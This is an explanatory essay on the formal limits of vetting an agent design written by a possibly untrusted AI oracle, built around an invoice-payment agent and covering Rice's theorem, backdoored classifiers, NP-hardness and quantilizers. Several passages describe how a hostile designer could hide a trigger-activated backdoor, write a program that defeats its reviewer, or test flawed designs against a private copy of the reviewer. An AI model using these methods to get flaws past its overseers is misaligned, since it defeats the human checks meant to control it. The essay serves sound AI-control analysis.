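# Formal limits on verifying an agent design's behavior by inspecting it

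## The problem of vetting a design written by a capable AI system

In writing about AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions, and people decide what to do with its answers. An agent takes actions itself, such as sending emails or moving money. When somebody asks an oracle how to build an agent, the oracle delivers a design, which may be source code, a trained neural network, a training recipe with its data, or a mixture of these. The people who asked must then decide from this material whether to run the agent.

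The oracle's isolation holds while the design is only text on a screen. Once people build the agent and switch it on, something the oracle designed is acting in the world, and the restriction to answering questions no longer covers it. The only remaining barrier is the reviewer, meaning the person or program that examines the design and accepts or rejects it. Computability theory, computer security and cryptography all contain theorems about how much a reviewer can establish by reading a design, and most of them set limits. These theorems assume little about motive. They require at most that the designer, meaning whoever or whatever wrote the design, might want a flaw to be accepted, and some of the limits hold even for an honest designer.

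### Where the proposal comes from

People were already proposing question-answering superintelligences in the 2000s, usually arguing that a system that only answers questions would need no goals and so could do no harm. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky (2008) replied that such a system still has to pick good answers out of all possible responses, which takes a powerful search with side effects its builders may not foresee. Yudkowsky also considered the question of what source code would make an AI act rightly in every case, and argued that an oracle able to answer it would have to be "FAI-complete". FAI stands for Friendly AI, one that shares human values, and the term imitates "AI-complete", a label for problems that can't be solved without solving all of artificial intelligence. On this view, asking the oracle saves no work, because whoever built it had already solved the problem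 of Friendly AI.

*Thinking Inside the Box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), is the standard academic treatment of the idea. It reviews methods of controlling an oracle and concludes that an oracle might well be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain dangerous. Steve Byrnes later made a more hopeful case in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. Byrnes suggested that if an oracle is too weak for people's needs, they can ask it for advice on building a stronger successor and make the changes themselves, or ask it how to design a safe agent. Byrnes offered this with low confidence, and added a note in 2022 that the post has errors and no longer reflects the author's thinking. The post also assumes an oracle that always gives honest and non-manipulative answers. When a commenter objected that nobody knows how to build one, Byrnes agreed that the post assumed this without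 arguing for it.

Under that assumption, the reviewer has little to check for besides honest mistakes. Without it, the safeguards on the oracle do little to help the reviewer. Byrnes favored a rule that advanced AI systems may do nothing except output pixels onto a screen, partly because outside auditors might be able to verify compliance. But the rule doesn't restrict what the pixels show, so a system could easily output a complete agent design while following it.

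Yudkowsky's argument does not settle the matter either. It concerns producing a good design, and checking a design could be much easier than producing one, as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving it. People disagree about whether humans can check the work of a system more capable than themselves. The requirement in Yudkowsky's question is also about as broad as possible, and a buyer might accept much less than an agent that always does the right thing.

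Reviewing what AI systems write is already daily work at the companies that build them. Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes about 90 percent of the code of Claude Code, which is itself an agent that writes and runs software. Changes to Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September. The Claude Code team, whose separate repository is under similar pressure, calls manual, line-by-line review there "incredibly difficult if not impossible". By November, Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, put the share of the team's code that Claude both writes and reviews at about 90 percent.

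By the team's own measures, this works. Between June and September, accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that engineers later had to undo fell by over 40 percent. The second figure, though, counts only mistakes that somebody noticed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports a retrospective analysis in which an automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat service. It would have missed the other two thirds or so, and those bugs were accidental. A designer who wanted a flaw to pass could put it where review was likely to miss it.

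Wang and colleagues also rely on being able to undo a bad change quickly. That works better for a programming tool than for an agent whose mistakes are hard to reverse, such as one that sends money to strangers.

### A payment agent

Suppose a company asks an oracle for an agent that pays its invoices. The oracle returns a design with three parts. The first is a control program, a few hundred lines long, that either sends the bank a payment order for each incoming invoice or holds the invoice. The control program chooses between these using the second part, a classifier, which is a neural network that takes the scanned page as input and outputs "pay" or "hold". The third part is a compiler, which translates the control program into a form a computer can run. The company's only requirement is that the agent never pay an account that is not on an approved list.

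This requirement is modest. An agent could pay the wrong amount, or pay the same bill twice, and still meet it, as would an agent that never paid anybody. The requirement is also unusually clear, since a clerk could check any single payment order by looking up the account number. A specification is a precise written statement of the behavior that people require of a design, and few of the things people want from an agent will ever have one this clear. If reading the design cannot guarantee that an agent meets even this requirement, it is unlikely to guarantee good conduct in general.

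The requirement doesn't specify where in the agent the comparison with the list takes place. If the control program looks up the account number in the list immediately before every order, a faulty classifier can at worst send money to the wrong approved supplier. But the design might instead let the classifier judge whether an invoice comes from an approved supplier, and have the control program pay whatever account is printed on the page. An oracle could give reasonable arguments for this design, such as that suppliers change banks and scanners misread digits. Whether the agent meets the requirement would then depend on the behavior of a neural network, so a reviewer could understand every line of the control program and still not know whether the agent meets it.

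### What a reviewer reads and what a reviewer wants to know

A program is a finite list of instructions that determines what a computer does with any given input. People write and read it as source code, which a compiler translates into an executable, the machine instructions that the computer runs. The classifier has only a few simple instructions. Almost everything a reviewer would want to understand is in its weights, the numbers, often millions or billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A reviewer can print out every weight but won't find a rule about invoices in any single one.

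Two programs have the same behavior if they produce the same output on every input. A property is behavioral if programs with the same behavior either all have it or all lack it. "Never pays an account that is not on the approved list" is behavioral. If *A* is the approved list, this property requires that for every input *x*, every account that the program *p* pays on input *x* belongs to *A*. A textual property depends on how the program is written. Examples are "has fewer than 300 lines" and "calls the lookup function before each payment instruction". Any competent tool can check textual properties of this kind, but they do not guarantee the behavioral one, since a program can call the lookup function and ignore the result. The reviewer therefore needs an argument that connects the program's text to the behavior the company cares about.

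Inspection means making that argument from the source code or the weights, without relying on watching the agent in use. Testing means running the agent on chosen inputs before deployment and observing what it does. Testing gives solid evidence about the inputs tried and much weaker evidence about the far larger number left untried. A page of 1,000 by 1,000 dots, each black or white, can take 2^1,000,000 forms, a number with about 301,000 digits. If the classifier goes wrong on one input in a billion, a million tests on randomly drawn inputs will miss the fault with probability (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 99.9 percent. This may be tolerable for accidental faults, because ordinary use will seldom trigger them either. But the fault's rarity offers no protection if the designer knows which inputs trigger it and can arrange for one to arrive in the mail.

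Run-time checking monitors the agent's actions as it operates, without inspecting its inner workings. The company could place a small separate program between the agent and the bank that refuses any order to an account not on the list, so nobody would have to understand the classifier. This works only if every order passes through the checker and a machine can test the requirement order by order, as it can here but not for many other requirements. In practice, engineers combine all these methods. Wang and colleagues describe how Anthropic runs tests before anybody proposes a change, has AI reviewers read the change, and then releases it gradually so that people can watch for trouble, on the understanding that each layer misses some problems.

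A reviewer can make a false acceptance, approving a design that violates the specification, or a false rejection, turning away one that satisfies it. Either error is easy to avoid alone, since a reviewer who rejects everything never makes a false acceptance. So calling a review method "safe" means little unless we also know how many sound designs it rejects. For the payment agent, a false acceptance is worse, because it may lose the company money that no bank will recover, while a false rejection causes some delay and perhaps the loss of a useful tool. A sensible company would therefore tolerate many false rejections, as long as it eventually approved a usable design.

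Every check also relies on a trusted base, which is the hardware, software and assumptions that it does not examine but that must be right for it to mean anything. "Trusted" means only that the check relies on these things, whether or not they deserve it. For somebody reading the control program, the trusted base includes the editor that displays the text, the compiler, the operating system and the processor. It also includes the approved list, because a thief who can add an account to the list can collect money from an agent that meets its requirement perfectly. Engineers try to keep the base small enough to examine by other means. In the payment example, the oracle supplied the compiler, so a reviewer who reads only the control program is relying on the designer's own tool to turn the approved text into the program that runs.

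### Three questions about the text

A program's text determines its behavior once the programming language and the input are fixed, counting the clock and any random numbers as input. But working out what the program will do can be extremely hard, even if it is short. For example, the control program might also search in the background for positive whole numbers with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* and *n* greater than 2, and pay an outside account as soon as it finds some. The code would be easy to follow, but until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, no reviewer could have said for certain whether the payment would ever go out. Rice's theorem, a 1953 result, shows that the difficulty is general, because no single procedure can decide a nontrivial behavioral property correctly for every program. The difficulty exists even when nobody intends harm. The company's obvious response is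 to refuse any design its reviewers cannot follow and ask for a simpler one.

The text under review may not match what actually runs. A reviewer may fully understand the source code and find the lookup where it should be, even though the compiler left it out of the executable. Similarly, the classifier's weights on the company's server may differ from those under review. Reading more carefully does not help, since the flaw is not in the text. The reviewer needs a way to establish that the reviewed code and weights correspond to what runs, preferably without relying on the designer's tools.

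A designer can hide behavior in a design even when the reviewer has its complete and genuine text. Suppose the compiler is honest and the reviewer can see every weight. The designer may still have trained the classifier to output "pay" whenever a scan contains a certain faint pattern of dots. A hidden change of this sort is called a backdoor, and the input that activates it is called a trigger. For some constructions, cryptographers can show that no efficient algorithm could find the backdoor, assuming that certain mathematical problems are hard. Refusing whatever looks suspicious is then much weaker protection than it is against a tangled control program. In the worst case, no feasible examination can distinguish the flawed classifier from a sound one, so a reviewer who is determined to reject the flawed one must also reject the sound one.

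## What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem covers programs in every language, so stating it requires a definition of "program" that does not depend on a particular language. The usual choice is the Turing machine, an idealized computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a finite number of internal states and an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol. At every step, the machine reads one square. A fixed table then determines, from the current state and the symbol, what to write there, whether to move one square left or right, and which state comes next. The machine halts when it enters one of certain states, and whatever is on the tape is its output.

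A Turing machine may run forever on some inputs without producing an output, so the function it computes, called a partial computable function, may have no value for those inputs. The Church–Turing thesis, which nearly all computer scientists accept, holds that Turing machines can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that, under known physics, even a superintelligent machine could not compute more than a Turing machine can. If so, what follows applies to an AI reviewer as much as to a human one.

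A procedure decides a yes-or-no question if it always stops and always gives the right answer. The halting problem asks, for a program *P* and an input *w*, whether *P* eventually halts when it runs on *w*. Turing proved that no procedure decides this for all *P* and *w*. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a short version of the proof. Number all programs, and suppose that a procedure *D* could always tell whether program *n* halts on input *n*. Then somebody could write a program *G* that takes a number *n*, runs *D* on it, and loops forever if *D* answers "halts" but stops if *D* answers "runs forever". *G* also has a number, and when *G* runs on that number, it halts exactly when *D* answers that it won't, so *D* is wrong about *G*.

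### The theorem and its proof

Every behavioral property corresponds to a set *S* of partial computable functions. *S* is non-trivial if it contains some but not all of the partial computable functions. By Rice's theorem, if *S* is non-trivial, no procedure can decide for every program *p* whether the function *p* computes belongs to *S*.

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, worked with the set of outputs a program can produce, not with the whole function. This version fits the payment agent well. Suppose each run of the agent handles one invoice and ends with either a payment order or a hold. The company then requires that the set of accounts the agent ever pays contain only accounts on the approved list.

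The proof shows that a reviewer who could correctly judge every payment agent could also solve the halting problem. For any program *P* and input *w*, one can write an agent that responds to every invoice by first simulating *P* on *w* in its own memory, without sending anything to the bank. If the simulation ends, the agent pays an account that is not on the list, which violates the requirement. The agent meets the requirement if *P* runs forever, because it then never pays anyone. A correct verdict on this agent would therefore show whether *P* halts on *w*.

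Suppose the company had a reviewer who could read any design, always reached a verdict and was always right. Anyone could then find out whether *P* halts on *w* by pasting *P* and *w* into the template for this agent, submitting the result and reading the answer from the verdict. Since no procedure decides the halting problem, no such reviewer can exist.

The same construction works for any non-trivial property. A program that always loops computes a function with no value on any input, and that function either has the property or lacks it. If it has the property, let *G* be a program whose function lacks it. A new program first simulates *P* on *w* and then runs *G* on its own input. It behaves like *G* if *P* halts on *w* and loops forever if not, so it has the property exactly when *P* does not halt, and deciding the property would again decide halting. If the looping program's function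 lacks the property, let *G* be a program whose function has it, and the new program then has the property exactly when *P* halts.

The theorem rules out a reviewer who covers every program, always reaches a verdict, and is never wrong, though any two of these are possible together. A reviewer who reaches a verdict on every program and makes no false acceptances must therefore make some false rejections.

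### Confirming a violation and confirming safety

If an agent is unsafe, the company can in principle find out by running it with the bank disconnected. An invoice is a finite file, so the company can list all possible invoices. It runs the agent for one step on the first invoice, then for two steps on each of the first two, then for three steps on each of the first three, and so on. The agent eventually runs for any given number of steps on every invoice, so if any invoice leads to a forbidden payment, this procedure will find it.

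If no invoice causes a violation, the search runs forever without reporting anything. No procedure can eventually confirm every safe agent without ever confirming an unsafe one. If one existed, the company could alternate between running it and searching for violations. One of the two would eventually stop, and that would decide whether the agent is safe.

Pérez-Acle proves this asymmetry for a rule of the form "never perform the forbidden operation", and shows that for some other requirements no procedure can confirm all the violations either. Two examples are that a program's published output must not depend on a secret and that every request must eventually get an answer. A company that wanted every valid invoice paid eventually would have this problem, because the agent might still pay an invoice tomorrow that it has left unpaid for a year. Pérez-Acle also shows that a longer rulebook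 does not solve the problem. Any machine-checkable rulebook of *n* bits that never admits a non-compliant program leaves out some compliant program only about *n* bits long.

### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem applies only to methods that must handle infinitely many agents, and Rice noted that there will always be "special methods for particular functions". Undecidability has no meaning for a single design, because either a one-line program that prints "safe" or one that prints "unsafe" gives the right answer for it. The theorem doesn't show how hard it is to find out which program is right for any particular agent.

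No general method can decide whether a Turing machine halts, but people have settled the question for every machine with five states and two symbols that starts on a blank tape. There are nearly 17 trillion of these machines, and a well-known puzzle is to find which of those that halt runs longest. Since 1989 the best candidate had been one that halts after 47,176,870 steps. For decades a few dozen others seemed to run forever, but nobody could prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled all of them and proved that the 1989 candidate runs longest.

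Programs that defeat analysis also seem to be uncommon. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs written to contradict the checker, and concluded that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. This is less reassuring when the designer might have reasons to write an atypical program.

Unlike Rice's theorem, the second incompleteness theorem, which Kurt Gödel published in 1931, applies to single designs. Suppose the reviewer accepts an agent only with a proof in some fixed formal system *F* that is consistent, has rules a machine can check, and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, *F* cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose also that an agent searches through all the proofs in *F* for a contradiction and pays an outsider if it finds one. Because *F* is consistent, the agent never pays and is therefore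 safe, but proving this in *F* would amount to proving in *F* that *F* is consistent, which is impossible. A stronger system could prove the agent safe, though a sensible company would refuse it anyway, since paying invoices doesn't require a search for contradictions in arithmetic.

Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, so the company can reject designs based on how they are written. It could require the control program to follow a fixed template, in which the only instruction that reaches the bank sits inside a routine that first looks up the account and stops if it is missing. A simple tool can check whether a program fits the template, and one proof about the template then covers every program that fits it. Many safe agents would fail the check because they are written differently, but the theorem does not rule out a check that rejects some safe agents.

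Another option is to restrict the programming language. A reply in the forum thread *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* gives the example of Coq, a language for writing programs and proofs, in which every program that passes the type checker halts. Guaranteeing that programs halt does not remove the whole difficulty, because the closing theorem of Rice's 1953 paper establishes the same impossibility for programs that halt on every input. Rice remarks that narrowing the class further, to the primitive recursive functions, does not help.

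A modified version of the payment agent shows why. It measures the length of the invoice file, *n*, and simulates *P* on *w* for *n* steps. If *P* has halted by then, the agent pays an outsider, and otherwise it holds the invoice. This agent finishes quickly on every invoice, but it is safe only if *P* never halts on *w*. If *P* halts after a billion steps, for example, an invoice a billion characters long will trigger the payment. Because there are infinitely many possible invoices, no general method can decide whether such agents are safe, even though each one always finishes.

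### The cost of checking finite systems

Real companies can limit both the size of an invoice and the time an agent spends on it. The number of possible runs is then finite, so undecidability no longer applies and a reviewer could in principle try them all. The remaining obstacle is the time and computation needed to do so.

A computer with *M* bits of memory has 2^*M* possible states. If it runs without further input, then within 2^*M* steps it must either halt or return to an earlier state, from which it will repeat itself forever. Running it for 2^*M* steps therefore shows whether it halts. A supercomputer that went through 10^18 states a second would take two weeks to run through every state of an 80-bit memory, 40,000 years for 100 bits, and about three times the age of the universe for 120 bits. An ordinary laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 137 billion bits, so its number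 of possible states has some 41 billion digits.

Reading a program can be far quicker than trying every state. But Pérez-Acle proves that when a requirement covers only the first *T* steps of a run, any checker that is always right must take essentially *T* steps on some programs. Reading the code of those programs is barely faster than running them.

The classifier raises a similar problem even though it does a fixed amount of arithmetic on each page. In a common type of neural network, each unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Let 1 stand for a black dot and 0 for a white one. A unit that computes max(0, *x* + *y* − 1) outputs 1 only if *x* and *y* are both 1, so it is a logical AND. A unit that computes 1 − *x* is a NOT. A designer can combine these units to build any logical circuit as a network of about the same size.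 Deciding whether some page makes the network output "pay" is then the same problem as deciding whether some input makes the circuit output 1.

The circuit question was proved NP-complete in the early 1970s. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in that class. Finding a page that fools the classifier is therefore NP-hard, and establishing that no such page exists is coNP-hard, the equivalent for "no" answers. Unless P equals NP, no method can do either for every network in time bounded by a power of the network's size. The asymmetry between violations and safety is milder here. Running the network once on a bad page proves the classifier faulty, but the absence of bad pages need not have a short proof unless NP equals coNP.

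These are worst-case results. Chip designers routinely use automatic solvers on very large circuits, and the solvers often succeed because real circuits have structure they can exploit. A reviewer could well succeed with a particular classifier, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

### From programs in general to AI systems

Several authors have used these results to argue about what people can know about advanced AI. The best-known example is *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). They treat a superintelligent machine as a program that takes the state of the world as input and acts on the world according to its output, and they assume a precise definition of harm. They then consider a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine on an arbitrary input and afterwards harms humans. This is the same construction as the payment agent, with harm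 in place of the payment, and it shows that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether harm will follow.

The argument up to this point is correct and applies to programs in general. To extend it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine must be able to simulate any Turing machine on any input, and that its language contains at least one harmful operation. They conclude that no algorithm can contain the machine, which would mean stopping it when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise.

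The conclusion does not follow for one fixed design, because a machine that can simulate any program need not act on the results. Suppose the payment agent included a complete interpreter that could run any program a supplier attached to an invoice, but every payment order still had to pass through the lookup routine. Nobody could predict in general what the interpreter would compute, but the proof that the agent never pays an unlisted account would still take only a few lines, since it doesn't depend on what the interpreter computes. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, makes the related objection that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

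Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs, but hold that a system meant to deal with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not be restricted in this way. They may be right, but this is a judgment about engineering, and computability theory doesn't support it. Their definition of containment is also so strict that a controller that stopped every doubtful program would fail to meet it, even if no harm ever got through. Their claim that the best available outcome is a small but positive error rate applies to a controller that must sort all programs correctly, not to one that may reject doubtful ones.

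Fox objects for a different reason. Rice's theorem covers properties of the function a machine computes, and Fox argues that many of the things people want from AI depend on how the machine computes it. A machine might write a secret on its tape and erase it before giving a harmless answer. It would compute the same function as a machine that never touched the secret, but someone watching the tape could learn the secret. Similarly, Fox suggests that a machine that takes a year to make each moral decision is not a moral machine, whatever it decides. If containment and morality depend on how a machine computes its answers, they are not purely behavioral, and Rice's theorem alone cannot show that they are undecidable.

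This is correct about the theorem's scope, but it is little help to a reviewer. Fox acknowledges that a property that depends partly on how a program computes can still be undecidable. For example, the company could add a speed limit to its requirement for the always-halting payment agent, generous enough to let the agent simulate *n* steps on an invoice of length *n*. The combined requirement is no longer purely behavioral, since a slower agent that made the same payments would fail it. But the agent always meets the speed limit, so it satisfies the combined requirement exactly when *P* never halts. Fox's argument changes nothing for a single fixed design, because Rice's theorem does not rule out verifying one.

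A more constructive response is to build systems that provably have the desired property, rather than judge arbitrary programs. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept that no procedure can sort all AI systems into aligned and misaligned. They propose building systems only from components proven to have the property, using only operations proven to preserve it. A system built this way has the property however many components it contains. They also want every system to reach a final state after a limited number of steps. Neural networks that pass each input once through a fixed series of layers already do this, but people usually turn a language model into an agent by running it in a loop, which can remove the guarantee. To restore it, they propose a counter that forces the whole system to stop.

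For a fixed design, the argument from components is sound if the proofs are correct and cover what the components do together. The argument from halting also needs a limit on input size. In the journal version of *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) write that guaranteed halting also makes other non-trivial properties decidable, but Rice's closing theorem contradicts this unless input size is limited too. Their own example limits inputs to *L* bits, so a reviewer can try all 2^*L* of them. They call this intractable and suggest that designers aim for something like 2^80 possibilities at most, far fewer than a scanned page allows. They also say that halting makes alignment decidable but does not make any system aligned.

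More practically, Melo and colleagues suggest a run-time check, in which a program they call a judge replaces any unacceptable output with a harmless one. In the payment example, the judge is the lookup in the approved list. The guarantee then depends on the judge, and they recognize that writing one is the hard part for most goals.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that finiteness does not make verification possible. The argument relies on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot. A finite structure is a finite collection of objects with relations between them, such as "comes directly after". A first-order sentence is a statement about them built from "and", "or", "not", "for every object" and "there is an object". Trakhtenbrot proved that no procedure can list exactly the first-order sentences that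 are true in every finite structure, if the vocabulary includes at least one relation between pairs of objects.

The proof again uses the halting problem. For any Turing machine, one can write a sentence that describes a complete record of its run as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each square of the tape. The sentence requires that the top row show the starting position, that each later row follow from the one above by the machine's table, and that some row contain a halting state. If the machine halts, its record is a finite structure that makes the sentence true, but no finite structure does so if the machine runs forever. The negation of the sentence is therefore true in every finite structure exactly when the machine never halts. A procedure that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would thus confirm every case of non-halting, which is impossible.

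Gumbau Mezquita reads the finite structures as hardware configurations and the sentence as a safety requirement. It follows that no algorithm can certify, for every such requirement, that it holds on all finite configurations. This limit can apply even when the program is fixed. For example, an agent might simulate *P* using whatever memory it finds and pay an outsider if *P* halts before the memory runs out. Exhaustive search would show whether the agent pays on any one computer, but no general method can settle this for computers of every size. Gumbau Mezquita grants that checking one fixed finite structure is decidable, and a company that has chosen a server needs to know only about that server.

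The paper also claims that checking even one fixed environment can take too much computation, because some requirements make the problem PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows as a power of the input's size. Assuming that P differs from PSPACE, Gumbau Mezquita infers that no method is faster than exponential. But that assumption rules out only methods whose running time grows as a power of the input's size, and some growth rates fall between that and exponential. The result also covers a family of requirements, so a particular one, such as the approved list, may be easy to check.

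Gumbau Mezquita wants a guarantee across all configurations mainly because an advanced agent may rewrite itself, and nobody knows in advance what it will become. The paper applies Rice's theorem to the property of staying safe, and proves that for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next version will be safe if the present one is. If an agent can rewrite itself without restriction, approval of the first version is little evidence that later ones are safe. The payment agent does not need to rewrite itself, so the company can install it without the ability to change its own code and require any new version to be reviewed as a new design.

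## Designs chosen by an author who may want a flaw to pass

Rice's theorem concerns a reviewer who must judge every possible program. The company that wants a payment agent has to judge only the one program its designer chose. The company can reject any design its reviewers don't understand, but the designer can search for a program they will misjudge.

### Review that errs only by rejecting

A reviewer is sound if it accepts only designs that meet the specification, and complete if it accepts all of them. Rice's theorem implies that, for any nontrivial behavioral property, no program that always reaches a verdict can be both. A sound program that always reaches a verdict must therefore reject some designs that meet the specification.

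The Linux operating system applies this principle to small programs, written in a format called eBPF, that users can load into the kernel. The kernel is the core of the system, where a faulty program could do a lot of damage, so a part of it called the verifier first checks each program and rejects it unless it can establish that the program is safe. *Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a safe program that the verifier rejects. The program writes two records into an 800-byte space. The first takes up *u* bytes, where *u* is between 0 and 800. The second starts where the first ends and can take up at most 800 − *u* bytes, so the two always fit. But the verifier tracks the range of each quantity separately and loses the connection between them. It adds the maximum of *u*, which is 800, to the maximum of 800 − *u*, which is also 800, gets 1,600, and rejects the program.

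This caution makes extra work for honest programmers. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 software changes that developers made because the verifier had rejected a safe program. In 27 of them, the developers had to split a large program that exceeded the verifier's internal limits.

A sound method can also fail because the program that carries it out has bugs. Researchers have built an extension that lets a programmer supply a proof of safety when the verifier can't find one itself, and a checker inside the kernel then examines the proof. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in that checker, which sometimes accepted a step of the proof without checking it. They showed that forged proofs could get unsafe programs accepted. A hostile programmer would look for such a forgery, though an honest one would be unlikely to produce it by accident.

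### A program that contradicts its reviewer

A designer who has the code of a fixed reviewer program that always returns a verdict can write a program that the reviewer misclassifies. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, used this argument to show that no procedure can identify every virus. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by inserting a copy of itself, possibly altered. Suppose a procedure *D* could correctly classify every program as a virus or not. Then somebody could write a program that runs *D* on itself and infects other programs only if *D* classifies it as not a virus, so *D*'s classification would be wrong either way.

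Let *R* be the company's reviewer program. The designer puts a copy of *R* inside the payment agent, and the agent runs *R* on its own source code whenever an invoice arrives. If *R* accepts, the agent pays an account that is not on the approved list, so *R* has accepted an unsafe agent. If *R* rejects, the agent holds the invoice, so *R* has rejected an agent that never pays anybody and is therefore safe.

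The agent needs access to its own source code, and the company could not prevent this by stopping it from reading its own files. This follows from a theorem that Stephen Kleene published in 1938. For any computable procedure *Q* that takes two inputs, there is a program *p* that, on every input *y*, does what *Q* does on the pair (*p*, *y*). So a programmer can write any program as if it had its own text available. Here *Q* runs *R* on its first input and then pays or holds the invoice in its second.

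To build such a program, the designer can start with a text *T* that has a gap in it. *T* contains instructions to take the text in the gap, put a copy of it into that text's own gap, and run *R* on the result. The designer then fills the gap with *T* itself. When the finished program runs, it assembles *T* with *T* in the gap, which is its own complete text.

Rice's theorem already implies that *R* is wrong about some program. The self-referential argument also gives the designer a mechanical way to turn *R*'s code into a program that *R* misjudges. If *R* doesn't always reach a verdict, the agent may wait forever for one. It then pays nobody, but the company never finds out that it is safe.

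This does no harm to a sound reviewer, which must reject the agent. If it accepted, the agent would pay an outsider and the reviewer would not be sound. After the rejection, the agent holds every invoice, so the company loses only an agent that never pays a bill.

A company choosing a payment agent can reject designs more freely than an antivirus vendor can reject programs. Evans points out in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that a detector could catch every virus by flagging every program, but that vendors have to balance missed viruses against false alarms that annoy their customers. Those customers run thousands of programs and expect nearly all of them to work. The company needs only one agent, so it can turn down a hundred designs and still get what it needs from the next. But Cohen warned that cautious restrictions on sharing information tend to make a system less and less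 usable, until its users are isolated from each other. A company that rejects too many designs could likewise end up with no agent.

The contradictory agent is also easy to exclude in practice. It has to contain *R* and have time to run it, so limits on the agent's length and speed may be enough. But the designer can instead use a private copy of *R* to test flawed designs until one passes. If *R* wrongly accepts one flawed design in a million, and the designer can test a thousand a second, this takes about 17 minutes on average. Cohen gives the example of an attacker who knows that a detector looks for viruses with "1234567" on the first line, and changes the line to "123456". Cohen concluded that no detector can catch every virus, although some detector can catch any particular one.

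Keeping the reviewer's code secret makes such a search harder, and so does using human reviewers, because nobody can copy them. But neither measure makes an unsound reviewer sound, and a capable designer may be able to predict what a human reviewer will overlook.

### How much depends on who picks

Suppose that 2^40 designs, about a trillion, would pass the company's review, and that 2^10 of these, or 1,024, have a flaw that the reviewer misses. If the company picked one of the passing designs at random, the probability of getting a flawed one would be 2^10/2^40 = 2^−30, or about one in a billion. If a hostile designer picked from the same passing designs and could find a flawed one, the probability would be 1.

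A good record with ordinary submissions is therefore weak evidence about hostile ones. The company could test its reviewer on a million randomly chosen designs and would probably never see a false acceptance, because the expected number in that sample is about 0.001. The test would accurately measure the probability of a false acceptance for a random design but provide no information about the probability for a hostile submission.

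The company can protect itself by limiting the designer's choice, even if it never learns to recognize the flaw. Suppose it drew *N* passing designs at random and let the designer choose among them. The chance that at least one was flawed would be at most *N* × 2^−30, which is about one in a million for a thousand designs. The designer would need around a billion random designs before a flawed one was likely to be among them.

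### Quantilizers

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, proposed a way to limit choice. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced it, illustrates the problem with an AI system told to make money on the stock market. A system that looks for the most profitable action may find one that causes a market crash, because its goal doesn't account for crashes.

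Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability and might describe what a human would do in the same situation. The quantilizer ranks the actions by how well they achieve the goal, keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction *q* of the total probability, and picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. Each remaining action is then 1/*q* times as likely as before. For any cost that is never negative, including one nobody has thought of, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer picks from the top tenth, and its expected cost is at most ten times as high.

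For designs, the base distribution could be a random choice among the 2^40 that pass review. If a design chosen this way has a 2^−30 probability of being flawed, choosing at random from only the best 1 in 1,024 raises that probability to at most 2^−20, even if every flawed design ranks near the top. But if the company needs a design so good that only one in 2^30 would do, the bound rises to 1, so the method no longer guarantees anything.

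*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. A random pick is very likely fine, but selecting as hard as possible for some feature might leave only bad apples. The survey also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. This is a serious problem here because an untrusted oracle might say it had picked a design at random, and the company could not tell from the design whether this was true. The company would need to sample designs itself, from a source it had reason to trust.

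Weaker selection also produces worse designs. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that limiting how strongly an AI system optimizes would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile as a safeguard. This objection is serious for a system that has to compete with others at hard tasks, but less so for an agent that pays invoices, where an adequate design is enough.

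### Restricting the choice at random

If an adequate design is enough, the company could in theory generate random texts until one passed review, but in practice it would never finish because almost no random text is a working program. The oracle's ability to find working designs makes it useful, but also lets it pick a flawed one. Fischer (2024), in *How to safely use an optimizer*, proposes letting the oracle search while randomly restricting what it may submit.

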